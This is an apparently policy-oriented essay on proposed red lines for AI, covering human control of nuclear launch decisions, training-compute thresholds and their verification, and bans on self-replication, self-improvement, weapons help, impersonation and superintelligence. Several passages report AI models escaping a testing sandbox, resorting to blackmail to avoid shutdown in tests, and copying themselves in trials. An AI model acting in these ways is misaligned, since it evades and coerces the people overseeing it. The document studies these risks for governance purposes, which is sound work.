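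Even if a human must give the order, software could still in effect decide whether nuclear weapons are used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software mistakenly recommends a launch once in 20 years on average. If the president would refuse nine out of ten mistaken recommendations, the chance of a mistaken launch is 0.5 per cent a year. If the president has come to trust the software and would refuse only one in ten, the chance is 4.5 per cent a year, nine times as great, although a human gives the order in both cases.

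A president would have good reason to doubt software that recommended a launch. If a real attack were likely only once in 200 years, and the software always caught it but also gave a false alarm once every 20 years, ten out of eleven recommendations to launch would be mistaken. But Mennesson and Harjani warn that people under pressure may rely too much on a recommendation from software because it seems more objective than a colleague's opinion. They add that there is little data for testing such software.

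In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty when the early-warning system reported five American missiles. He told his superiors, correctly, that it was a false alarm. The system's satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Petrov had no authority to launch weapons himself, so Biden and Xi's wording would allow a government to replace him with software, as long as a person higher in the chain of command gave any order to launch.

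The broader British, French and American promise would cover Petrov's role, because he was informing the decision. It covers the stages where software is most likely to mislead people, but it is also harder to apply, because it is hard to say which actions are "critical" to informing a president. Checking a missile warning surely is, while sorting satellite pictures the week before might or might not be.

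### How the line does on the five tests

Human control over the launch order passes the first test, because either a person gave the order or nobody did. It does less well on uniqueness, because governments have also talked about human control of everything critical to the decision, human control of the whole command system, and human involvement in major operations. If American and Chinese officials had each been asked to write down their shared rule without consulting one another, their answers would probably have matched more easily after Lima than after Shenzhen.

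The United States and China both recognize that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, at least in the wording they agreed on in 2024. Recognition elsewhere is patchy. Russia, which has one of the two largest arsenals, has not joined them. North Korea's 2022 law calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy endangers its command system, though the law may still leave a person to carry out the strike.

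The line clearly fails the test of visibility. Fujimoto and Benz compare AI with the missiles covered by a 1987 treaty, under which inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No equivalent measurement exists for AI, and no government is likely to show a rival the software that handles its warnings. Even a nuclear explosion would not reveal whether a person had ordered it.

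There are also some recognisable stopping places beyond the line, such as letting software launch only in retaliation, or only once the country's leaders are dead. But the fifth test matters less here than it did for the nuclear threshold. Schelling thought crossing a limit had to be dramatic, so that each side would fear what came next, whereas a government could automate its launches secretly in peacetime without alarming anyone.

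A simpler reason for leaders to keep control is that few of them want to give it to anyone or anything else. But a rival can weaken this reluctance, because leaders who expect an attack to kill them within minutes may prefer automatic retaliation to none. Human control may therefore depend less on promises about AI than on whether each side leaves the other's leaders enough time and safety to decide for themselves.

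### Why autonomous weapons are harder

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human orders. Governments have discussed them in Geneva for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty. The discussions expanded to New York in 2025, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*.

Many governments and campaigners want a rule that requires "meaningful human control" over attacks. Others prefer different wording, such as the "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" in American policy. In 2018 China proposed banning only weapons that had several features at once, one of which was that nobody could stop them once they had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would have restricted very little.

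A nuclear launch is a single, rare decision that at most a few people have the authority to make, whereas conventional war involves thousands of decisions a day. Suppose an operator sends 50 drones to destroy any tanks they find in a certain area. The operator has a good idea of what the drones will hit if the area is one kilometre across and they fly for ten minutes, but very little idea if it is 100 kilometres across and they search for three days. The operator's control decreases gradually between these two cases, and no particular distance or time stands out as the place to draw a line.

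There is also no record of restraint to protect with autonomous weapons. Warships have carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically since about 1980, because a sailor may react too slowly. A rule of "none" would outlaw these guns, so negotiators have to look for a rule of "some", which Schelling thought enemies would find hard to share. Armies also have more to gain from crossing this line, because a drone that can finish its attack alone still works after the enemy has jammed its radio link. A president gains little from letting software order a nuclear strike.

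### Whether a promise that costs nothing is worth having

Biden and Xi gave up no weapons and accepted no inspections when they affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. If a government that planned to automate its launches would have made the same promise, rivals cannot infer from the promise whether a government has such plans.

Similar declarations have had little visible effect. In *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, Croucher (2026) notes that the leaders of five nuclear powers said in January 2022 that nobody must ever fight a nuclear war, and that Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later and began hinting at nuclear use. Strictly speaking, Russia has not broken that pledge, since it has not used a nuclear weapon. When Putin endorsed the same sentence in Shenzhen, he added that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according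 to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The case for such promises is stronger when the parties want the same thing. In laboratory games, people could often coordinate after a single nonbinding message, and neither Washington nor Beijing wants a faulty program to start a nuclear war. Experts quoted in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026) thought that nonbinding agreements like the one in Lima could still reduce risks and build trust. A public promise may also help people inside a government, because an officer asked to approve a system that launches by default can object that the president has already ruled it out.

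Governments have also acted as though this wording matters. China avoided it for some time before accepting it, which suggests that Beijing saw it as a commitment. Mennesson and Harjani draw a similar conclusion from the UN vote, since the nuclear powers would probably not have opposed a nonbinding text that they expected to have no influence. But the vote also makes the promise in Lima less impressive. The nuclear powers that promised human control of the final order would not support a text that also covered their warning systems, where software is more likely to mislead a president.

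In the same resolution, the Assembly urged nuclear powers to publish policies on keeping these systems under human control, and to report voluntarily on how they carry out those policies. Rivals could not verify such a policy, but they could ask specific questions about it, such as whether a launch would go ahead if the president said nothing.

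## Training-compute limits

A rival can't see whether a government has kept humans in charge of its nuclear launches, but it can look for signs of large-scale AI training. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that can use as much electricity as a town. A limit on training compute is harder to place, though, because the amount of computing rises along a smooth scale with no natural stopping point.

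Lawmakers in the European Union and California have still set thresholds for training compute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) went further and drafted a treaty in which the United States and China would lead a ban on training above a fixed amount of compute.

### How to count to 10²⁵

FLOP measures total operations, while FLOPS measures operations per second (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*). *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025) describes two ways to estimate the total, one from the model and one from the hardware.

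The first way to estimate training compute starts from the model's parameters, which are its adjustable numbers. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text, the computer performs about six operations per parameter, two to predict the token and four to work out how to correct the prediction. A model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens therefore needs about 6*ND* operations. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴. Training it on another 2 trillion tokens would bring the total to 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold of 10²⁵ in European law, but users would probably not notice the difference.

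The hardware method estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the running time. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform 989 trillion operations a second. Ten thousand of them working at 40 per cent of top speed would perform 10²⁵ operations in just over 29 days.

Both methods need care. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula correctly gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Counting all the parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly put the model above the European threshold. Regulators also have to decide which computing to count. The European Commission includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in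 new regulatory guidelines*.

Compute became the leading candidate for a bright line partly because there was no better one. Scher and his co-authors would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. *Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, adds that compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can measure it early and that outsiders can verify it. A model's size is also easy to grasp, even for a diplomat who has no idea how the model works.

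### Thresholds in law and in the draft treaty

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as having "systemic risk" unless its developer can persuade the Commission otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Commission can designate a smaller model if it is just as capable, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine those who breach them since 2 August 2026. EU legislators postponed other parts of the act this year, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) shows no delay for general-purpose models.

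American rules have used a threshold ten times as high. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California then adopted the same threshold in SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

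The draft treaty sets a much lower limit and is the only one of these texts that forbids anything. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, although by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval, given on site, from both American and Chinese inspectors. The proposal is part of a wider campaign to prohibit superintelligence, and it admits that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

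| Training compute (FLOP) | Source of the number | What happens above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Draft treaty | Inspectors must approve the run | Proposal |
| 10²³ | Draft treaty, for retraining older models | Ban | Proposal |
| 10²³ | Commission guidelines | The model probably counts as general-purpose | In use, not binding |
| 10²⁴ | Draft treaty | Ban | Proposal |
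| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Extra safety duties | Enforceable |
| 10²⁶ | Biden's executive order | Report to the government | Revoked |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | Safety plans and incident reports | In force |

### Whether a treaty can make a number stand out

Schelling's argument against a 10-kiloton cap on nuclear weapons applies almost unchanged to limits on training compute. Nothing like the start of a chain reaction happens at 10²⁵ operations, and a model trained with slightly more compute than that is much like one trained with slightly less. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, so they chose a low limit to be safe.

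But Schelling also noticed that people who can talk to each other often settle on round numbers. His example was a car salesman who calculates a rock-bottom price of $2,507.63 and is practically asking the customer to take off the last $7.63. On a scale of powers of ten, only whole exponents are round. This leaves far fewer choices, and people are unlikely to confuse them because each is ten times the last. However, 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ are equally round, and all have supporters. If American and Chinese officials each had to write down a limit without consulting one another, they could easily pick different exponents.

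The size of the largest existing model might stand out more. An open letter of March 2023 drew such a line when it asked developers to pause the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. But companies often keep the size of their best model secret, and freezing everyone at the current level would favour whoever is ahead. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead over China at about seven months. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance.

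Treaties have made arbitrary numbers matter before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Schelling thought enemies could not find this kind of cap by guessing, but a treaty let them write it down. Each later accused the other of exceeding the cap, which was hard to settle while the only evidence was distant seismic readings, but the cap lasted. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of warships and made the great powers scrap dozens of them. Some navies then built cruisers that secretly exceeded the limit, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936 after Japan withdrew.

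A treaty can make a number unique and common knowledge, at least among the countries that sign. The United States and China have not agreed on one, and Beijing can infer little from a number in European or Californian law about what Washington would accept. Signing a treaty also cannot make a small breach dramatic. The draft treaty tries to do this by declaring that anybody who trains a model beyond the limits without permission will be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, much as governments treat a few foreign soldiers just inside the border as an invasion. But if a company overshot by 5 per cent, few governments would believe the presumption, and they would probably argue about how to count.

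Developers who pass 10²⁵ could also stop at 10²⁶ or any higher power of ten. They do not seem to fear crossing the European line at 10²⁵. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. The law only imposes extra duties above that line, so these crossings would not mean it had failed. But they would make the same number harder to use as a prohibition later, because everybody will have seen developers cross it repeatedly without disaster.

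### How a fixed number wears away

Scher and colleagues assume that improvements in algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. At that rate, a result that took 10²⁵ FLOP when EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023 would take a twenty-seventh of that three years later, or about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

The assumed rate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, but their data were consistent with a halving time of five to 14 months. Over three years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 6 with the longest halving time and about 150 with the shortest.

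| Time for the requirement to halve | Efficiency gain per year | What a 10²⁵ result needs after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 4.4 × 10²³ |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 6.8 × 10²² |

AI has changed a good deal since 2023, and the current rate could lie outside this range. Progress is also uneven. By the same study's estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement about sevenfold by itself. A treaty that assumed a steady threefold gain each year could fall about two years behind after a single advance of that size.

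Compute used after training weakens the limit further. A model often does better if it can work longer on each question, or try many answers and choose among them. If this helped as much as ten times more training compute, an illustrative figure, the middle estimate would fall from 4.4 × 10²³ to 4.4 × 10²². The draft treaty would allow a training run of that size if the inspectors approved it, and it sets no cap on the compute used to run an existing model.

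The limit on unregistered hardware would also weaken over time. The draft lets people keep clusters of up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, without registering them. At the assumed rate of algorithmic progress, a single H100 could do more after three years than the whole cluster could at the start. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research into better algorithms as well, though they admit that this would normally be a bad idea. Finke agrees that a cap on compute alone would not pause AI development. But "no research that advances towards superintelligence" is a much vaguer line than a FLOP limit, and inspectors would have to enforce it mainly through intelligence work, interviews and whistleblowers.

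Regulators could keep changing the threshold, but whether to raise or lower it depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to catch models with a certain dangerous ability should fall as algorithms improve. One meant to catch the most advanced models of the day, which is how the EU defines systemic risk, should rise because developers keep using more compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train top models grew by a factor of 1.5 billion in fourteen years, or about 4.5 times a year. The AI Act obliges the Commission to adjust its threshold when technological change makes that necessary. The Commission listed a review among its priorities in February, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but by April it had not committed to a change.

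Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise the compute limit whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. The draft treaty would let the head of its technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days, after which either the United States or China could veto the change. These are sensible ways to keep a limit accurate, but they weaken its authority. The nuclear threshold has become stronger partly because it has stayed in the same place since 1945. A fixed compute limit would soon allow what it was meant to prevent, but changing it every year would give rivals a regular chance to renegotiate. Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing on a schedule in advance, such as cutting the limit to a third of its previous value every January, so that each side would already know next year's number.

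### What inspectors could check

Advanced AI chips are the easiest part of a training-compute limit to monitor because they are expensive and few companies can make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking the chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could count them on site and install cameras to check that they stay there. Inspectors might also be able to verify the location of future chips from how quickly the chips answer signals from servers around the world, provided nobody can extract the secret key that identifies each chip.

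Electricity use helps to reveal large sites. A data centre that uses a gigawatt is hard to hide, but 16 H100s and their servers draw only about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as eight electric kettles. At top speed, such a cluster would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A hundred such clusters, with about $50 million worth of chips in total, could in principle do it in a week if they worked together without delays. Slow connections between clusters make this much harder in practice, though Scher and Thiergart expect training across many sites to keep improving.

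It is harder to tell what a data centre is doing than to locate it. A centre with 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of top speed would reach 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. To rule out a single forbidden run in a year, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.9 per cent of the centre's computing time. A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy the same centre for a month, so the 10²⁴ limit that Scher and colleagues prefer for safety is much harder to verify than a limit of 10²⁶.

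Scher and Thiergart describe several ways to do this accounting. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trusted, although building one would be difficult. They could also restrict the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions need to send out little more than text. A narrow connection would therefore cripple large training runs but barely affect ordinary use. Most of the methods they considered still needed years of development in 2024, and they doubted that power readings alone could reliably distinguish one kind of work from another.

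Inspectors cannot count algorithms, so they may miss a discovery that would weaken the limit everywhere. A researcher who finds a way to train models with a tenth of the compute may leave no record of it outside a notebook.

### Chips and uranium

Many proposals for controlling chips borrow from the control of nuclear material. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several treat chips much as nuclear inspectors treat enriched uranium, as a scarce physical ingredient that is easier to control than knowledge. In one, Mauricio Baker argues that verifying limits on AI could become about as manageable as verifying past nuclear agreements if governments focus on chips and prepare early.

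Uranium enrichment also gives the best reason to think that an agreed number on a smooth scale can matter. The isotope that sustains a chain reaction makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, 3 to 5 per cent of the uranium used in most power stations, and about 90 per cent of the uranium used in weapons. The IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched at 20 per cent or above, and the 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to 3.67 per cent. Uranium does not change abruptly at either figure. Yet when Iran enriched to 20 per cent and then 60 per cent in 2021, inspectors could measure each step, and other governments treated it as a serious warning.

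However, the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not shrink every year. The IAEA has long used 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched uranium, as its rough figure for one weapon. If bomb designs had improved as quickly as AI algorithms are assumed to, that figure would have dropped below one kilogram in three years, and inspectors would have had to start over with much smaller quantities.

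Hatz reports two further differences, from work by Girish Sastry and colleagues. Chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive. And once a developer releases a trained model's weights (the values of its parameters), other people can copy and run it without repeating the training. A stolen model, unlike a stolen bomb, can be copied to every computer able to run it. Loading a different program is also enough to switch a chip from permitted to forbidden work, whereas reactor fuel needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb.

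Hatz's answer to such objections is that an analogy can be useful even where it fails, because it gives people precise terms for the differences and helps them avoid policies that won't transfer. This is a fair defence of making the comparison, but it isn't evidence that controls on chips would work. The works in the review mostly concern early attempts to control the bomb, strategy, international institutions and safety regulation. The tradition of non-use is not one of Hatz's categories, and a compute limit has more in common with the rules on who may make a bomb than with that tradition. Those rules have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but besides the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea and South Africa have also built them, though South Africa later dismantled its own.

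## Proposed red lines for AI behaviour and capability

A limit on training compute is an indirect way to prevent what people fear, such as a model that copies itself onto other people's computers or helps somebody make a biological weapon. Since 2024, scientists, campaigners and UN officials have proposed red lines that would ban such behaviour and capabilities directly. Better algorithms would make a compute limit obsolete but not these bans, though it is often harder to tell whether a developer has broken a ban.

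### From Beijing to Bridgetown

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings about catastrophic risks from AI. They proposed five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No AI system should:

- be capable of replicating or upgrading itself unless a human has explicitly approved and helped
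- act to "unduly" increase its own power
- "substantially" increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause "serious" financial losses or similar harm
- be able to "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

Four of the five red lines depend on a word of degree, so somebody would still have to decide how much power is undue or which losses are serious. The scientists knew the list was unfinished and asked for ways to make the lines precise before any system came close to crossing them. They also wanted developers to have to show that their systems would not cross them.

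The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. It has more than 300 prominent signatories, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. Its text proposes no specific red line. An accompanying FAQ gives ten examples, from nuclear launch to children's safety, but the organisers endorse none of them and leave the wording to scientists and diplomats.

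Segerie, who runs the French Center for AI Safety and was one of the Call's lead organisers, later said that including a specific line would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project". Even the core team was too unsure of the wording, and he thought some versions would have done more harm than good. The team shared a goal and could talk for as long as it liked, so rival governments will probably find it harder to agree on wording.

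The organisers take encouragement from their workshops, where the same six subjects kept coming up:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI
- offensive hacking
- autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

But participants who name the same subject may still draw the line in different places. The organisers had also published their examples before the workshops began, so the participants may not have thought of the subjects independently. Schelling's exercise, in which people try to write down the same exact rule, would be a better test.

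In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement proposing a single line, a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks). The ban would last until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that developers could do so safely and controllably. A 2026 campaign page, *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats both conditions and adds that nobody should design AI that can control weapons of mass destruction, copy itself, improve itself autonomously or resist shutdown.

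UN officials have mostly called for red lines without specifying them. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, came closest to specifying one in *HRC63*, a speech of 7 September (Türk, 2026). He described AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off, as "too powerful", and urged countries that host or supply AI companies to unite around "agreed red lines".

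AI models had already escaped confinement and attempted blackmail in some form. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July OpenAI confirmed one of its models had broken out of a sandbox, a closed testing environment, and reached the AI company Hugging Face. More than one laboratory had also published tests in which models resorted to something like blackmail. Prothom Alo's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'* reports that Anthropic, Meta and others had similar incidents while testing AI agents. Fifteen American state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve the evidence, but governments had no agreed response to a model's escape.

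Two weeks after Türk's speech, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). On 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, closed a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, by asking governments to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks. The elements listed in *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (allAfrica, 2026) include shared testing methods, transparency and independent evaluation, but no ban on any ability. Guterres wants the framework within a year (Xinhua, 2026, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*), a timetable that runs well past the Call's deadline.

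Guterres has been firmer about how people use AI. He told the Security Council the next day that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and again asked for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). But any line will need the support of the United States, where most of the leading companies are. In February the US delegate to a summit in India said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," as quoted in The Star's *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit* (2026).

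### Five candidates

The table applies the five tests to five of the proposed lines. The judgements are rough, and some depend on the exact wording.

| Proposed ban | Different in kind? | Unique? | Recognised in common? | Breach visible? | No obvious stop beyond it? | Already reached in part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication without permission | Yes for the act, no for the ability | Partly | By many scientists | Only if somebody finds the copy | Yes | Yes, in tests |
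| Help with weapons of mass destruction | No | No | Yes, in principle | Seldom | No | Probably |
| Impersonating humans | Yes | Partly | Partly | Often, eventually | No | Yes, widely |
| Self-improvement without human control | No | No | By many scientists | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Building superintelligence | No | Partly | No | Perhaps too late | Yes | In some fields |

A ban on self-replication comes closest to the kind of line Schelling had in mind, provided the ban covers an act. Either a model has copied itself onto a computer its developers do not control, or it hasn't. There is also no obvious stopping place after the first copy. If every copy made one more each day, there would be more than a thousand after ten days.

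The Beijing statement and the Call's example both forbid systems that are *able* to replicate without permission, and ability is a matter of degree. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly available models had made working copies of themselves in 50 and 90 per cent of trials. Responding to a similar point, Segerie said this showed that replication was possible in principle, but that the models of the time could not do it at full scale on the internet. The distinction is reasonable, but a line at "full scale" would need a numerical threshold, such as how many computers a model can reach or how long its copies survive.

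The ban on AI helping people to make weapons of mass destruction has the broadest support, because almost every government condemns such help. Segerie points out that in September 2025 President Trump promised the UN an AI system for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, even though his government rejected centralised governance of AI.

Textbooks and search engines also help people who want to make weapons, so a ban on AI help has to specify how much help is too much. Suppose that 2 per cent of amateurs could complete a dangerous laboratory procedure without AI and 3 per cent could with it. One evaluator could truthfully report a 50 per cent increase and another an increase of one percentage point, and they might well disagree about whether it was substantial. In September 2025 Guterres told the Security Council that AI must never lower the barriers to acquiring prohibited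 weapons. This wording avoids the word "substantially", but read literally it would ban any model that teaches chemistry well. Segerie said his campaign had not proposed that line.

Existing models have probably gone part of the way. According to the Call's organisers, in 2025 Anthropic rated the risk of biological misuse from its newest models as medium, and OpenAI rated it as high. Crossing the line is also less frightening because there is an obvious stopping place beyond it, the making of the weapon itself, which treaties on chemical and biological weapons already forbid.

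The Call's example on impersonation would prohibit AI systems that deceive people into thinking they are talking to a human. This is a difference in kind, because a system either discloses that it is an AI or does not. But fraudsters already use cloned voices, and in a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, people in short text conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when its instructions gave it a persona. California has required some bots to identify themselves since 2019. The ban can work as an ordinary law, which people sometimes break and courts sometimes enforce, but not like the nuclear threshold, because another case of impersonation doesn't make people wonder where the deception will stop.

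The phrase "without human control" makes a red line on self-improvement hard to draw. Developers already use models to write most of their code, test other models and produce training feedback, so AI is helping to build its successors. A rule that a person must approve every change would be simple, but developers could comply with it while barely checking the changes. An engineer who reviews ten changes in an eight-hour day has 48 minutes for each, while one who reviews a thousand has about 29 seconds.

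OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to define the danger by the speed of progress instead. As Segerie quotes it, OpenAI's "critical" threshold includes a model that can make a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep this up for several months. In 2025, Anthropic used a threshold of two years of average progress in one. Nothing makes these factors of five and two more obvious choices than three or ten. Outsiders would also find a breach very hard to see, because it would happen inside the company.

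Superintelligence does well on the fifth test, since nobody can say where events would stop once machines outdid people at everything. But developers are likely to approach it gradually and unevenly. Computers have beaten the best humans at chess since the 1990s, and AI now outdoes them in parts of mathematics. Segerie calls the concept "very blurry" and thinks developers may well reach it in small steps. Governments might then recognise a breach only when it was too late to do much about it. He therefore wants an earlier line at self-improvement, though that line is even harder to place.

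The conditions for lifting the ban on superintelligence could also cause disputes. The nuclear threshold has no such conditions. A government ahead in the race could announce that scientists now agreed superintelligence was safe, and a government behind could deny it, so someone both sides trusted would have to judge whether there was a consensus.

### Whether people can create a threshold by agreeing on one

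When Segerie presented the Global Call on the forum LessWrong, a critic who posts as habryka objected that almost none of its examples were red lines. The critic wanted a clear threshold that would trigger drastic action when crossed, but said that AI had arguably already helped with weapons of mass destruction, that governments were using it for mass surveillance, and that many systems were impersonating humans. The critic added that models kept improving on tests of self-replication, with no "schelling threshold", meaning a focal point of the kind Schelling described.

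To make the point, the critic invented three more red lines, against AI that threatens a large share of jobs, says inaccurate things or takes water from places short of it. All three would be terrible policies, but the critic saw nothing in the Call that distinguished them from its own examples. The critic also expected conflict later, because people had signed up to very different things. This is a complaint about a lack of common knowledge, since the signatories knew that the others wanted red lines but not which ones.

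The critic is right about most of the list but ignores that some rules are clearer than others. People have broken the rule on impersonation many times, but it is easy to say what would break it, which is not yet true of the rule on substantial help with weapons. The Call's example on nuclear launch is also fairly clear, though it extends to "critical command-and-control decisions", which goes beyond the wording Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima.

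Segerie conceded that limits on what AI can do have a troublesome grey area, but argued that people can create a threshold where none exists. Safety rules for aircraft and nuclear power stations, for example, might allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year. That limit could have been ten times higher or lower, but he thinks it matters that one exists. He suggested that a treaty could state the principle and leave a technical body to define the details and update them. Guterres has similarly said that people trust aviation and nuclear energy because society held their makers to account.

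These numbers work as limits even though they are arbitrary. American regulators have aimed to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below about 1 in 10,000 a year. If 400 reactors each had exactly that risk, there would be one such accident every 25 years on average. For large airliners, regulators require that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours.

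But neither limit relies on rivals guessing what each other will do. An aircraft manufacturer can read the rule and submit its calculations, and it cannot sell the aircraft until it receives a certificate. It knows its competitors must do the same. No regulator has such authority over both American and Chinese AI developers, let alone over either country's armed forces.

Aviation has no world regulator either, which helps Segerie's case. American and European authorities certify aircraft separately, and their standards are similar partly because manufacturers want to sell on both sides of the Atlantic. The Beijing scientists proposed the same incentive for AI: developers would be denied access to global markets unless their home country met an agreed standard. In a message to the Bridgetown summit, President Macron of France also argued for making market access conditional on AI safety principles.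 Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted AI to be sold only on the condition that buyers could cut it off in an emergency.

Market access could be a strong incentive for makers of products such as chatbots to comply with red lines, including the ban on impersonation. It is a much weaker incentive for a company or an army that uses a model only internally, and the dangers of self-improvement and superintelligence may begin with such models. Reactor safety shows what can happen without an incentive to sell abroad. Western safety rules did not stop the Soviet Union from building the reactors at Chernobyl, where one exploded in 1986.

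The aircraft limit also depends on a way of measuring risk that AI developers do not have. To show by testing alone that a failure is rarer than one in a billion hours, engineers would need about three billion hours of operation without a failure, so they calculate the rate from those of the parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Nobody knows how to divide a language model into parts with known failure rates. Segerie suggested, among some stricter examples, a ban on releasing any system that a panel of experts from an international institution judges to have a non-trivial chance of killing everyone. Without a shared method of measuring risk, the experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of a thousand.

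People can create a threshold by agreement, but for the most dangerous abilities they would also need to create an inspector and a way to measure them. Segerie accepts much of this, since he wants an agency that could inspect AI companies as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites. That makes his proposal more sensible, but rivals could not rely on the line until the agency existed.

### Lines that companies set for themselves

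The leading AI companies already have their own thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, they pledged to identify the levels at which severe risks, unless mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable". OpenAI's framework, for example, requires it to halt development of models above a critical level of hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. Since April 2025, OpenAI has reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

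Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. The company promised to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle, whatever other companies did. It removed its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, arguing that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace of development and it could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and publishes regular risk reports.

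Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise slowly, with no single moment that alarmed people. Harsher criticism came in November 2026, when a public statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its organisers cited the February decision.

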